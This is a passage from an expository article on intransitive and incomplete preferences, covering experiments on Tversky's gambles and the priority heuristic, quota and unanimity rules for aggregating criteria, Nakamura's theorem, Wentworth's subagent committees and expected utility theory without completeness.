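Tversky also did not report results for the stricter test, which adds the three percentages around a loop and can sometimes rule out transitive rankings that change between choices. Birnbaum and Gutierrez point out that he cited a 1963 paper by Morrison that recommended this test.

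## Later tests of ordered criteria and the priority heuristic

In 2006 the psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that most people choose between gambles by consulting criteria in a fixed order with fixed thresholds, a rule they called the priority heuristic. Their proposal was bolder than Tversky's, and it implied that most people would have cyclic preferences among his five gambles.

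### The priority heuristic

For two gambles that each pay either a higher or a lower amount, the rule has three steps:

1. Compare the lower payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize in either gamble, choose the gamble with the higher one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of winning the top prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the better chance.
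3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

People supposedly round the tenth in step 1 to a convenient number such as 5, 10 or 20, so with prizes near $100 the threshold is $10. The heuristic is a lexicographic semiorder whose order and thresholds are both fixed in advance. Birnbaum (2010) explains in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* that its inventors attribute the thresholds to the base-ten number system, so everyone who grew up with that system should share them.

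In Tversky's gambles the lower payoff is always zero, so step 1 never determines the choice. The chance of winning rises by 1/24, or 4.2 percentage points, from each gamble to the next.

| Distance between gambles | Difference in probability | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.2 points | larger prize |
| 2 steps | 8.3 points | larger prize |
| 3 steps | 12.5 points | better chance |
| 4 steps | 16.7 points | better chance |

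The heuristic therefore predicts a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. Each gamble beats two of the others and loses to the other two, so five of the ten possible triples are cyclic, the maximum for five options.

The main evidence for the heuristic was that it matched majority choices in published experiments, including Tversky's. Regenwetter and colleagues object that majority choices can form exactly the predicted cycle even if nobody in the sample uses the heuristic.

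### Tversky's gambles with larger samples

Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students in California, and the same gambles with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. Each student chose from all ten pairs twice, with the positions of the two gambles swapped the second time. For every pair, a majority in both groups chose the gamble with the better chance of winning. The priority heuristic predicts that choice for only three of the ten pairs.

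The true-and-error model uses repeated answers to separate real cycles from errors. It requires triples, so Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied it to a, c and e. In the first group, five students repeated the predicted cycle, five repeated the opposite cycle, and 220 repeated the ranking e, c, a. In the second group, one student repeated the predicted cycle and another repeated the opposite cycle.

These displays gave the probabilities as numbers, whereas Tversky had shown them only as parts of a disc. Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore tested 321 more students and 340 people recruited online, showing some only the discs and the rest discs with percentages.

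| Display | People | Estimated true cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, original prizes | 417 students | 5% |
| Numbers, prizes 100 times as large | 327 students | 1% |
| Discs with percentages | 161 students | 1.8% |
| Discs with percentages | 139 online | 1.1% |
| Discs only | 160 students | 5.8% |
| Discs only | 201 online | 5.8% |

The estimates could miss some people who use a threshold rule. Someone who ignores differences of 4 points but acts on differences of 8 would have cyclic preferences over the full set but rank a, c and e by probability. A broader count includes such people. Only 18 of the 417 students took the larger prize in all four neighbouring pairs, and five of them (1 per cent of the group) preferred e to a. In the group with larger prizes, 29 of 327 took the larger prize in all four pairs, and ten of them (3 per cent of the group) preferred e to a. Mistaken choices will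 have kept some others out of the count.

Tversky's looser screening criterion gives much higher figures. Among the online recruits who saw only discs, 27 per cent met it, not far below the 36 per cent in his own unselected group. Among those who also saw percentages, 19 per cent met it, although by the model's estimate only about 1 per cent of them had true cycles on a, c and e. Evidently, many people who meet the criterion do not have stable cycles.

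The difference between the displays suggests another explanation for the cycles that do occur. Two discs that differ by 1/24 can look identical. Someone who thinks they are equal will take the larger prize, but she will notice larger differences between discs. She would produce Tversky's cycle even if she always weighed prizes against probabilities.

### Linked sets of gambles

A person who uses a threshold rule should use the same thresholds wherever the same differences appear. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) tested this in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* with three sets of five gambles. Payoffs changed by $4 and probabilities by 4 percentage points from one gamble to the next. The table shows the first and last gambles in each set.

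| Set | First gamble | Last gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% chance of $84, otherwise $24 | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $8 |
| 2 | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $24 | 66% chance of $100, otherwise $8 |
| 3 | 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 66% chance of $84, otherwise nothing |

Suppose a student compares gambles first by their minimum payoff, ignoring a difference of $4 but not one of $16. She then compares them by probability, however small the difference, and finally by the larger prize. In set 1, she chooses the larger prize between neighbours but the higher minimum payoff between the two ends, so her preferences form a cycle. In set 3, she always chooses the better chance of winning, so there is no cycle. Together, these two patterns imply a cycle in set 2, where she should choose the better chance between neighbours and the higher minimum payoff between the ends.

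Across three experiments, 136 students answered every question many times over two sessions a week apart, and some of them played a chosen gamble for money. That gave 408 combinations of a student and a set of gambles. In 333 of them, the student's most common pattern of answers was the same whichever gamble came first, and only seven of those patterns were cycles. No student's answers fitted the priority heuristic. It also predicted the more popular gamble in only nine of 30 pairs, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

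Only one of the 136 students had cycles in two sets that a single threshold rule could explain, and that student showed the pattern described above. Another student repeatedly cycled in set 2, which required ignoring a $4 difference in the lower payoff, but acted on the same difference throughout set 1.

Birnbaum and Bahra also checked whether the first of these students obeyed a condition that every threshold rule must satisfy. The student violated it in 43 of 44 tests.

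### Tests that do not need a cycle

A threshold rule produces transitive preferences, without cycles, if its threshold is so small or so large that one criterion settles every comparison. The rarity of cycles is weak evidence against threshold rules in general, so Birnbaum looked for other conditions that they have to meet.

The student violated interactive independence. Under this condition, if two gambles are equal on some criterion, changing that criterion by the same amount in both should not affect the choice. Someone who consults criteria one at a time satisfies the condition, whatever her order and thresholds, because a criterion on which the options tie gives her no reason to choose either.

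Birnbaum asked 153 students to choose between a gamble that paid $95 or $5 and a safer one that paid $55 or $20. The chance of the higher payoff was the same in both gambles but varied from question to question.

| Chance of the higher payoff in both gambles | Chose the safer gamble |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 17% |

If people use threshold rules, these percentages should all be the same apart from slips, even if different people use different rules or pick a new one at random for each question. One would expect this pattern from people who weigh payoffs by their probabilities, since the extra $40 at the top matters more when the top payoff is likely, and the extra $15 at the bottom matters more when the top payoff is unlikely.

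The priority heuristic is not meant to apply when one gamble's expected payoff is more than twice the other's, so the first row does not count against it. But the ratio is only about 1.7 at both 10 and 90 per cent, and the share choosing the safer gamble still falls from 71 per cent at the former to 22 per cent at the latter.

Integrative independence is the condition that two changes, each too small to reverse a choice, cannot reverse it together. Birnbaum tested it on 242 students by changing the chance of winning and the lower payoffs, first separately and then together.

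| Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Chose the safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% |

No threshold rule fits the choices of someone who picks the safer gamble only in the last row, provided that a 40-point difference in probability counts equally at both ends of the scale. If probability decided that choice, it would also have decided the second row in favour of the safer gamble, because the probabilities and top prizes are the same there and the lower payoffs tie. If the lower payoff decided it, the lower payoff would also have decided the third row, unless she looks at probability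 first and finds a 40-point difference large enough. But then probability would have decided the last row too, which the second row has already ruled out.

With the same proviso, anyone who uses a threshold rule and picks the safer gamble in the last row must also pick it in the second or third. The percentage in the last row should therefore be no larger than the sum of the percentages in those two rows, which is 55. It was 79, so even a random mixture of threshold rules can't account for the answers.

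These results count against the whole family because they hold whatever the thresholds are. They also count against additive difference rules that compare prizes with prizes and probabilities with probabilities, because a criterion on which the options tie adds nothing to the total. The first test does not rule out regret theory or the most probable winner rule, which compare payoffs within each state and account for the state's probability.

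### Are repeated choices independent?

Regenwetter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cycles using the stricter test described earlier, which adds the percentages around a loop and allows for changing rankings. They applied it to Tversky's gambling data and to results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals.

Six of Tversky's eight students had percentages outside the permitted range, but only one was significantly outside it. Of 107 sets of group results, 12 fell outside the range. Four did so significantly, which is about the number chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. The clearest exception was a 2001 experiment in which four of 12 birds violated the test significantly.

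Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not preselected. Each student chose 20 times from each pair in three sets of gambles. One set used Tversky's probabilities with prizes adjusted for inflation, another had equal expected payoffs, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Only two of the 54 results were significant violations, both from the same student.

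In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but rejected the method. Someone whose preferences follow one cycle two thirds of the time and the reverse cycle the rest never has a transitive ranking. Yet her three percentages are about 67 each, and their total of 200 passes the test. Birnbaum argued that researchers should look at which answers occur together, as they do when they use the true-and-error model.

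He also questioned the assumption that a person's answers are independent of one another. Fifteen of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. In Birnbaum and Bahra's data, 18 of the 136 students gave 20 answers in one block of questions and the opposite 20 in another, and one reversed all 60 answers across the three sets. If answers were independent, the chance of reversing all 20 answers between any two given blocks would be less than one in a million.

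Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected in *Reply* that Birnbaum's statistical tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that their results do not replicate within the same person. These objections weaken the evidence for gradual drift. The complete reversals are harder to dismiss because they are obvious without a special test.

The dispute matters most for people who cycle only some of the time, because both methods would detect someone who used the priority heuristic on every question, even if she made errors on a tenth of them. She would choose a over c, c over e and e over a 90 per cent of the time each. Those percentages add up to 270, far above the limit, and she would also repeat the cycle from one round to the next. Neither method found many people like her.

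One of the 18 students came fairly close. This student chose a over b 90 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent and c over d 80 per cent, yet chose d over a 80 per cent of the time. Birnbaum points out that the full cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. In Regenwetter and colleagues' test, the departure from transitivity was not significant (p = 0.09).

### Evidence for intransitive rules

Some older replications found many more people like this student. Birnbaum and Gutierrez report that about a third of participants met Tversky's looser criterion in each of two experiments, one by Montgomery and one by Budescu and Weiss. Lindman and Lyons judged in 1978 that 22 of 42 people were more likely to have cyclic preferences than to rank the gambles by either prize or probability. Their comparison did not consider other transitive rankings or the possibility that people changed their minds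 between questions.

Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020) offer a newer defence in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*. They fitted a simplified additive difference model separately to each person's choices in six replications of Tversky's gambling experiment. The model fitted most people very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. They also found that many transitive patterns matched a rule based only on the prize or only on the probability.

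This is good evidence that comparing gambles one criterion at a time can describe choices in Tversky's task. It is weaker evidence of cycles, because an additive difference model can fit transitive preferences as well as intransitive ones, and changing rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. A good fit on gambles that pay a prize or nothing also does not show that people would pass Birnbaum's test of interactive independence, which needs two non-zero payoffs.

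In 2024, Ranyard and colleagues developed a probabilistic threshold model so that they could compare it directly with the additive difference model.

Estimates of how many people are intransitive also depend on the measure. An earlier brain-imaging study classed 18 of its 30 participants as intransitive, using an index its authors had devised. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, argued that the index was not based on a model of choice and reclassified the participants by two established criteria. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) still described violations of transitivity as rare and subject to debate.

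### How many people could be using a threshold rule?

The best estimates are that about 1 to 6 per cent of people have truly cyclic preferences among Tversky's gambles, and the estimates are highest when probabilities are shown only as discs. Birnbaum and Bahra estimated the rate at below 5 per cent for their own sets of gambles. Some of these people may not be using threshold rules. Of the 37 students who met Tversky's looser criterion in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment with discs, 26 violated interactive independence in both tests.

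There also can't be many people who use threshold rules without having cycles. In Birnbaum and Bahra's second and third experiments, 81 of 85 students reversed their choices more often in one direction than the other when a shared probability changed. In another of Birnbaum's experiments, 119 students answered eight questions the same way both times. He worked out the predictions of 480 threshold rules, covering every order of the criteria and every relevant range of thresholds, and only 15 of these students gave answers that matched any of them.

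Threshold rules therefore plausibly describe at most about one in ten people choosing between simple gambles, and perhaps one in 20 has cyclic preferences of the kind Tversky reported. People might still use such a rule for a narrow set of similar gambles and weigh payoffs against probabilities in other choices. These experiments also provide little evidence about Tversky's study of college applicants. The applicants' test scores were unreliable, so the students comparing them had a good reason to ignore small differences, whereas the gambles had exact probabilities and prizes.

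## Supermajority quotas: from cycles to undecided pairs

Majority voting can produce a cycle because a one-vote margin is enough to settle a pair. A more cautious chooser could require wider agreement among her criteria, which act as her inner voters. Under a quota rule, she prefers x to y only if at least q of her n inner voters do. If neither option reaches the quota, the pair is undecided, leaving a gap in her preferences.

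The quota must be more than half of n. With four inner voters and a quota of 2, an even split would make the agent prefer both x to y and y to x. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, note that a committee with such a rule could switch between two proposals forever. The lowest workable quota is therefore a simple majority. The highest is n, which amounts to unanimity if no inner voter is indifferent between two options.

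### Counting objections

Suppose a quota rule produces a cycle of m options. Each of the m preferences in the cycle has at least q supporters, so at most n − q inner voters object to it, and there are at most m(n − q) objections in total. But every inner voter must object at least once, since a voter that agreed with every step would have a cycle in its own ranking. So if m(n − q) is less than n, no cycle can arise among m options.

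If m(n − q) is at least n, some set of rankings produces a cycle. Divide the voters into m groups of at most n − q each, and give each group a different rotation of the order x₁, x₂, …, xₘ. The group with the original order ranks x₁ over x₂, x₂ over x₃ and so on, and objects only to the last step of the cycle, xₘ over x₁. Each of the other groups also objects to just one step, a different one for each group, so every step has at least q supporters. MacIver (2017) uses the same rotations to show that no fixed percentage short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options, because with N options each one can beat the next with a share of 1 − 1/N of the votes.

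A rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of options at which it can produce a cycle. For a quota rule requiring q of n votes, it is n/(n − q), rounded up, when q is below n, and infinite when q equals n. Freixas and Kurz trace this formula to Ferejohn and Grether (1974) and Peleg (1978).

The quota need not be the same for every option. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) derives a result by Polishchuk that covers this case. Suppose option x needs h(x) of the n votes to beat any other option, so it can win despite n − h(x) objections. Cycles are impossible exactly when the sum of n − h(x) over all the options is less than n. Someone with five criteria who is choosing between her present flat and two others could require three votes for the present flat and four for each of the others. The sum is then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is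 less than five, so no cycle can occur. If she lowered the requirement for one of the other flats to three votes, the sum would be five and a cycle could occur.

### Nakamura's theorem

Nakamura's theorem also covers rules that give some criteria more power than others. A winning coalition is a set of inner voters whose agreement is enough to make the chooser prefer one option to another. Let W be the collection of all winning coalitions, and let ν(W) be the smallest number of them that have no member in common. If some inner voter belongs to every winning coalition, ν(W) is infinite. For a finite set of options X, the theorem can be written as

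the chooser's preferences are acyclic for every set of acyclic inner rankings ⇔ |X| < ν(W).

A cycle must have at least ν(W) steps. Each step needs a winning coalition behind it, and if there are fewer than ν(W) steps, those coalitions share a member, whose own preferences would have to be cyclic. Conversely, ν(W) winning coalitions with no common member yield a cycle through a rotated profile, as with quotas. Under majority rule with five voters, any two winning coalitions overlap, but Freixas and Kurz point out that {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} have no member in common. The Nakamura number is therefore 3.

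An inner voter that belongs to every winning coalition has a veto, and one veto is enough to prevent cycles. For example, a buyer who prefers one flat to another only if it is cheaper and better on two of her other four criteria can never have a cycle, because a flat in the cycle would have to be cheaper than itself. If no inner voter has a veto, the Nakamura number is at most n, because each voter is missing from some winning coalition, and n such coalitions, one for each voter, have no member in common.

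Unequal weights can unintentionally give one criterion a veto. Five criteria with one vote each and a quota of 4 can produce a cycle among five options. If there are instead four criteria and price has two of the five votes, the other three criteria have only three votes between them. Nothing can then reach the quota without price, so cycles are impossible.

These results assume that the same coalitions win for every pair of options. Blair and Pollak (1982) dropped this assumption in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* and found that, when there are more options than voters, every acyclic rule that meets Arrow's other conditions still lets at least one voter veto a certain minimum number of pairwise decisions.

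### The price of avoiding cycles

Five is the smallest number of inner voters that allows a quota between majority and unanimity. The table compares the three possible quotas. The third column assumes that the five rankings are independent and random. The last column uses the copying model with λ = 0.5, so each criterion has an even chance of following the common ranking.

| Quota | Fewest options in a cycle | Undecided pairs, random rankings | Undecided pairs, partial agreement |
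|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 5 | 62.5% | 35% |
| 5 of 5 | no cycles | 93.75% | 76% |

When rankings are random, five inner voters can vote on a pair in 32 equally likely ways, of which 20 split 3 to 2, ten split 4 to 1 and two are unanimous. A quota of 4 therefore leaves the pair undecided in 20 of the 32 cases, and a quota of 5 leaves it undecided in 30.

A quota of 4 nearly eliminates cycles even where they remain possible. Under majority rule, about 7 per cent of triples are cyclic when five criteria rank the options at random. Under a quota of 4, a cycle needs five options, and each of the five criteria must rank them in a different rotation of the same order. Five random rankings of five options meet this condition with a probability of 1 in 8.64 million. But the quota also leaves the chooser without a preference in more than half of all pairs, or about a third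 if her criteria partly agree.

Large populations show the same trade-off in a more extreme form. *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules* (Balasko and Crès, 1997) treats every division of a population among the possible rankings as equally likely and finds that cycles become rare once the quota exceeds 53 per cent. *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (Tovey, 1997) shows that, as options are added, cycles become rare for any quota above one half, "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". With eight options there are 40,320 possible rankings, and the share of the population that prefers x to y has a standard deviation of only a quarter of a percentage point around one half, so hardly any pair reaches even 51 per cent.

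### Acyclic but intransitive

A quota between majority and unanimity can produce preferences that contain no cycle but are intransitive. Suppose three of five criteria rank the options x > y > z, one ranks them y > z > x, and one z > x > y. Under a quota of 4, x beats y and y beats z, each by 4 to 1. But x leads z by only 3 to 2, so that pair is undecided.

If at least q of n voters prefer x to y and at least q prefer y to z, then at least 2q − n voters hold both preferences and so prefer x to z. Support for x over z can therefore fall short of the quota. With a quota of 4 out of 5, for example, only three voters are certain to prefer x to z. Each further step in a chain can reduce this support by another n − q voters. After four steps, only one voter is certain to prefer the first option to the last, so the last could beat the first by 4 to 1 and close a cycle of five options.

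A chooser with these preferences might seem erratic. She would exchange z for y, and then y for x, but she would have no preference for exchanging z directly for x. Her choice between x and z can also depend on whether y is available. When all three are available, x is the only option that nothing beats. Without y, nothing beats z either, so she might choose z.

No intermediate quota avoids this. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, consider rules for three or more options that judge each pair separately, accept every preference that all the voters share and never add one that no voter holds. If such a rule always preserves transitivity, it must be an oligarchy, which prefers x to y exactly when every member of some fixed group does. Their proof shows that the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also be a winning coalition. Under a quota of q out of n voters, with q below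 n, two coalitions of q voters can overlap in fewer than q, so the condition fails. If all voters are to have equal power, the fixed group must include all of them, and the rule is unanimity.

### When one quota is enough for any number of options

A fixed quota can guarantee an undefeated option, even among unlimited options, if the inner rankings have some geometric structure. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, considered options that fill a bounded region of m dimensions without holes or dents, such as all the combinations of temperature and humidity that a heating system can produce. Each voter's preferences must be continuous and convex, which roughly means that a blend of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. Greenberg proved that a quota of d out of n voters guarantees an undefeated option if and only if d is greater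 than mn/(m + 1). The quota must therefore be more than half the voters in one dimension, more than two thirds in two dimensions, and more than three quarters in three.

*Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes a worst case that shows the bound is tight. Three voters have ideal points at the corners of a triangle, and each prefers whatever option is closest to its ideal point. From any point inside the triangle, a move straight towards one side brings the option closer to both corners on that side, so two of the three voters always favour some change.

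Greenberg's theorem guarantees an unbeaten option but doesn't rule out cycles among the others. If voters rank options by distance from an ideal point, the same bound rules out those cycles too. In a plane, each vote divides the ideal points along a straight line, with the winning majority's ideal points all on one side. If every winning majority has more than two thirds of the voters, any three majorities share a voter, so the winning sides of any three votes overlap. By Helly's theorem, all the winning sides then share a point. A voter whose ideal was that point would agree with every step of a cycle, which is impossible because a ranking by distance has no cycles.

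In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give conditions under which a quota of 64 per cent is enough in any number of dimensions, generalising their 1988 result. The voters' ideal points must be spread over a convex region without separate clusters (a σ-concave distribution). Any straight cut through the mean then leaves at most about 63.2 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the voters on one side. A voter whose ideal is at the mean is therefore on the winning side of every vote that reaches 64 per cent. Nothing can beat that voter's favourite under the 64 per cent rule, and cycles are impossible because the mean voter would have to agree with every step.

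In the triangle, the share of voters who can agree on a change depends on how the voters are spread. With one voter at each corner, two thirds can always agree on a change. If voters are spread evenly over the triangle, no more than five ninths can agree on a move away from its centre.

Crès and Ünver offer another reason to doubt that Greenberg's worst case is common. Constitutions and corporate charters rarely require majorities above 70 per cent, even though political platforms cover dozens of issues. They suggest that a few ideological dimensions tie these issues together. When they projected the worst case onto a randomly chosen low-dimensional space, the mean voter's position almost always became stable under simple majority as the number of issues grew.

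Neither theorem is much use to one person with a handful of criteria. Five ideal points are too few to form the distribution that Caplin and Nalebuff require. Greenberg's bound allows a quota short of unanimity only if there are at least two more voters than dimensions, and each added criterion often adds a dimension. Suppose someone divides a fixed renovation budget among five rooms, and each criterion favors spending more on a different room. Whatever the plan, taking a little money from one room and sharing it among the other four wins by 4 to 1. Because the budget is fixed, the plans have four dimensions, so Greenberg's bound requires all five votes.

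### What a quota predicts for one person

Someone who follows a quota of 4 out of 5 should choose consistently when an option wins on four or five criteria. When the split is 3 to 2, her choice should depend on something else, such as which option she already has or which one she saw first. The size of the differences should not matter unless it changes a ranking. A chooser who adds up scores would become gradually more consistent as one option's total lead grew.

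The rule also makes an implausible prediction about small improvements. If a landlord cuts the rent of a flat and changes nothing else, only one of the five criteria favours the cheaper version, so the chooser does not prefer it. She could instead prefer an option whenever at least one criterion favours it and at most one opposes it, but she would lose the guarantee against short cycles. If two criteria rank three options equally and the other three rank them in rotation, two criteria favour each step of the cycle and only one opposes it.

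May's experiment with marriage partners could not test an intermediate quota, because three criteria allow only a simple majority or unanimity. Independent gambles can test one, because the probability that one gamble pays more than another can take many values. By Steinhaus and Trybula's theorem, any quota above 61.8 per cent rules out cycles among three such gambles. In the triple that produced most cycles at Warwick, the winning probabilities were 2/3, 2/3 and 5/9, so a quota of 60 per cent predicts X over Y and Y over Z, with X and Z undecided. The students usually chose Y over X and Z over Y, so this quota predicts their choices badly. A quota above two thirds leaves all three pairs undecided and makes no prediction about their choices.

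That is indirect evidence from an experiment designed for a different purpose. A direct test would use options that differ on at least five criteria, establish how each person ranks them on every criterion, and repeat the questions. It would also have to let people decline to choose. In a forced choice, someone who prefers x to y and y to z but is undecided between x and z must pick one anyway. If she habitually falls back on a criterion that favours z, she will repeat a cycle that the quota did not produce.

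## Unanimity: how vetoes produce incomplete preferences

The unanimity rule gives every inner voter a veto. Unlike a quota of 4 out of 5, it gives a sensible result when the landlord cuts the rent. One criterion favours the cheaper flat and none opposes it, so the chooser prefers it. The drawback is that a single objection leaves a pair of options unranked.

In the original table of three options, there is an objection to every majority winner.

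| Pair | Majority winner | Criterion that objects | Result under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | 2 | gap |
| y and z | y | 3 | gap |
| z and x | z | 1 | gap |

In each pair, the option that loses under majority rule can't be preferred under unanimity either, because it scores lower on two criteria. Improving an option makes it preferred only if it no longer scores lower than the other option on any criterion. For example, raising x's second score from 1 to 3 makes x preferred to y, because x then ties on criterion 2 and leads on the other two. Adding a criterion can never create a preference between two incomparable options, because each still scores lower than the other on at least one existing criterion.

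### Why unanimity never produces a cycle

Suppose the chooser prefers x to y and y to z. Then every inner voter finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z. Each voter's preferences are transitive, so each also finds x at least as good as z. At least one voter strictly prefers x to y, and therefore strictly prefers x to z. So the chooser prefers x to z, which means her preferences are transitive. They also can't contain a cycle, because she would then prefer some option to itself, and no voter does.

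If the inner voters' own preferences are incomplete, an abstention has to count as a veto to keep the chooser's preferences transitive. Suppose one voter prefers x to y and y to z, while another prefers z to x and has no view on how y compares with either. If abstentions didn't count as vetoes, the chooser would prefer x to y and y to z but not x to z.

The veto must also apply at the last step of aggregation. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a chooser with several selves, each of which accepts one option as at least as good as another only if all its beliefs agree. The chooser accepts the comparison if any self does. If each self has just one belief, every disagreement between selves becomes a tie, and the sweetening test shows that such ties are not transitive.

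### Wentworth's pizza committee

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, based a general account of agents on the unanimity rule in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. His example is an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. If it has only one of the toppings, it won't trade it for the other. A committee of two behaves the same way if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushroom, and both must agree to any change.

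| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When members with vetoes disagree about pepperoni and mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap one for the other and back as long as the swaps were free. Wentworth argued that nobody could exploit such a committee, though he later changed his mind about whether its preferences are harmless, as *Why Not Subagents?* explains.

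He also claimed the converse, that a unanimous committee can represent any consistent preferences. By "consistent" he meant acyclic, but his construction also assumes transitivity, because he counts the agent as preferring B to A whenever a chain of preferences leads from A to B. The claim would fail without this assumption, because a unanimous committee cannot produce preferences that are acyclic but intransitive, whereas a committee with a quota of 4 out of 5 can.

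The mathematics behind the claim goes back to Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, who proved that any transitive ranking with gaps extends to a complete one. For a finite set of options, the extension works one gap at a time:

1. Pick an unranked pair and place either option above the other, say x above y.
2. Add whatever follows by transitivity. For example, anything already above x now goes above y too. This can't create a cycle, since that would require y to have been above x already.
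3. Repeat until no gaps remain.

Szpilrajn's theorem requires the axiom of choice for infinite sets. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof of a version that also allows indifference.

The committee has two members for each gap between a pair x and y. Both have complete extensions of the chooser's original preferences, one with x above y and the other with y above x. All the members share those original preferences, and for each gap at least two members disagree, so requiring unanimity reproduces the record exactly.

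This usually gives far more members than necessary. In *Partially Ordered Sets*, Dushnik and Miller (1941) defined the dimension of a record, now called its order dimension, as the smallest number of rankings needed to produce it by unanimity. The pizza agent's preferences have dimension 2. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set*, T. Hiraguchi proved that the dimension never exceeds the size of the largest group of options in which every pair is a gap.

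Two members are not always enough. Suppose the agent also likes olives, and consider the three pizzas with one topping and the three with two. The agent has a gap between pepperoni alone and mushroom with olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives. The same member can't do both, because every member prefers two toppings to either one of them alone. It would have to rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives, mushroom with olives above mushroom alone, mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, and pepperoni with olives above pepperoni alone, which is a cycle. The same argument applies to olives alone, so the committee needs three members, and with n toppings it needs n.

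### Committees that face uncertainty

Committee members who rank all guaranteed outcomes the same way may still disagree about gambles. Suppose they all prefer more money to less. A cautious member may prefer a guaranteed £50 to a coin toss for £110 or nothing, while a bolder one prefers the coin toss. Under unanimity, the committee then cannot rank these two options, although it can rank any two sums of money.

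Standard expected utility theory adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that a chooser who finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires that preferences that hold at every step of a convergent sequence of lotteries also hold in the limit.

Aumann dropped completeness from expected utility theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought that all the theory's axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of people, but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, 2021). His theory gives the chooser a single utility function whose expected value is higher for p than for q whenever she prefers p to q. The converse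 need not hold, so the function doesn't show which pairs she leaves unranked.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the gaps by using a set U of utility functions:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. This is a unanimous committee of expected utility maximisers. If the set of prizes is compact, such a set U exists exactly when the chooser's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Any finite list of prizes is compact, and so is any range of money that includes its lowest and highest amounts.

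The earlier version that they entered for a prize under the name Manolo Sr. (2002) traces the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who in 1944 mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" for people who can't compare everything, but did not work it out. That version also proves that the preferences determine the committee, apart from changes such as rescaling a member's utility function or adding a member whose function is a weighted sum of the others'. The added member makes no difference, because it objects only when one of the others does.

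In Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the members disagree about probabilities instead of tastes. The chooser has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she gives up her status quo only for an option she prefers.

Suppose someone thinks that the chance of rain is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and that she values money in proportion to its amount. A bet that wins £10 if it rains and loses £10 if it doesn't has an expected gain of between −£2 and +£2, so she turns it down. She turns down the opposite bet too. She would accept the first bet only if the prize for rain rose above £15, whereas someone who put the chance at exactly 50 per cent would accept any prize above £10.

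*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these two sources of gaps indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. Wentworth's conjecture, a problem he called wide open, involves both. He suggested that, under uncertainty, any system that can't be exploited, even one whose preferences depend on its history, is equivalent to a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers, each with its own probabilities and utility function.

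A reader of the essay pointed out that much of the mathematics already existed, citing Dubra and colleagues. Their theorem derives the committee when the probabilities are known. The closest result for unknown probabilities is in Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. Nau drops completeness from a standard theory of subjective probability and obtains a set of utility functions in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world. At least one member of the set must have separate probabilities and utilities, as an ordinary Bayesian does. To guarantee that every member does, Nau had to strengthen the axiom that keeps the value of prizes independent of the state.

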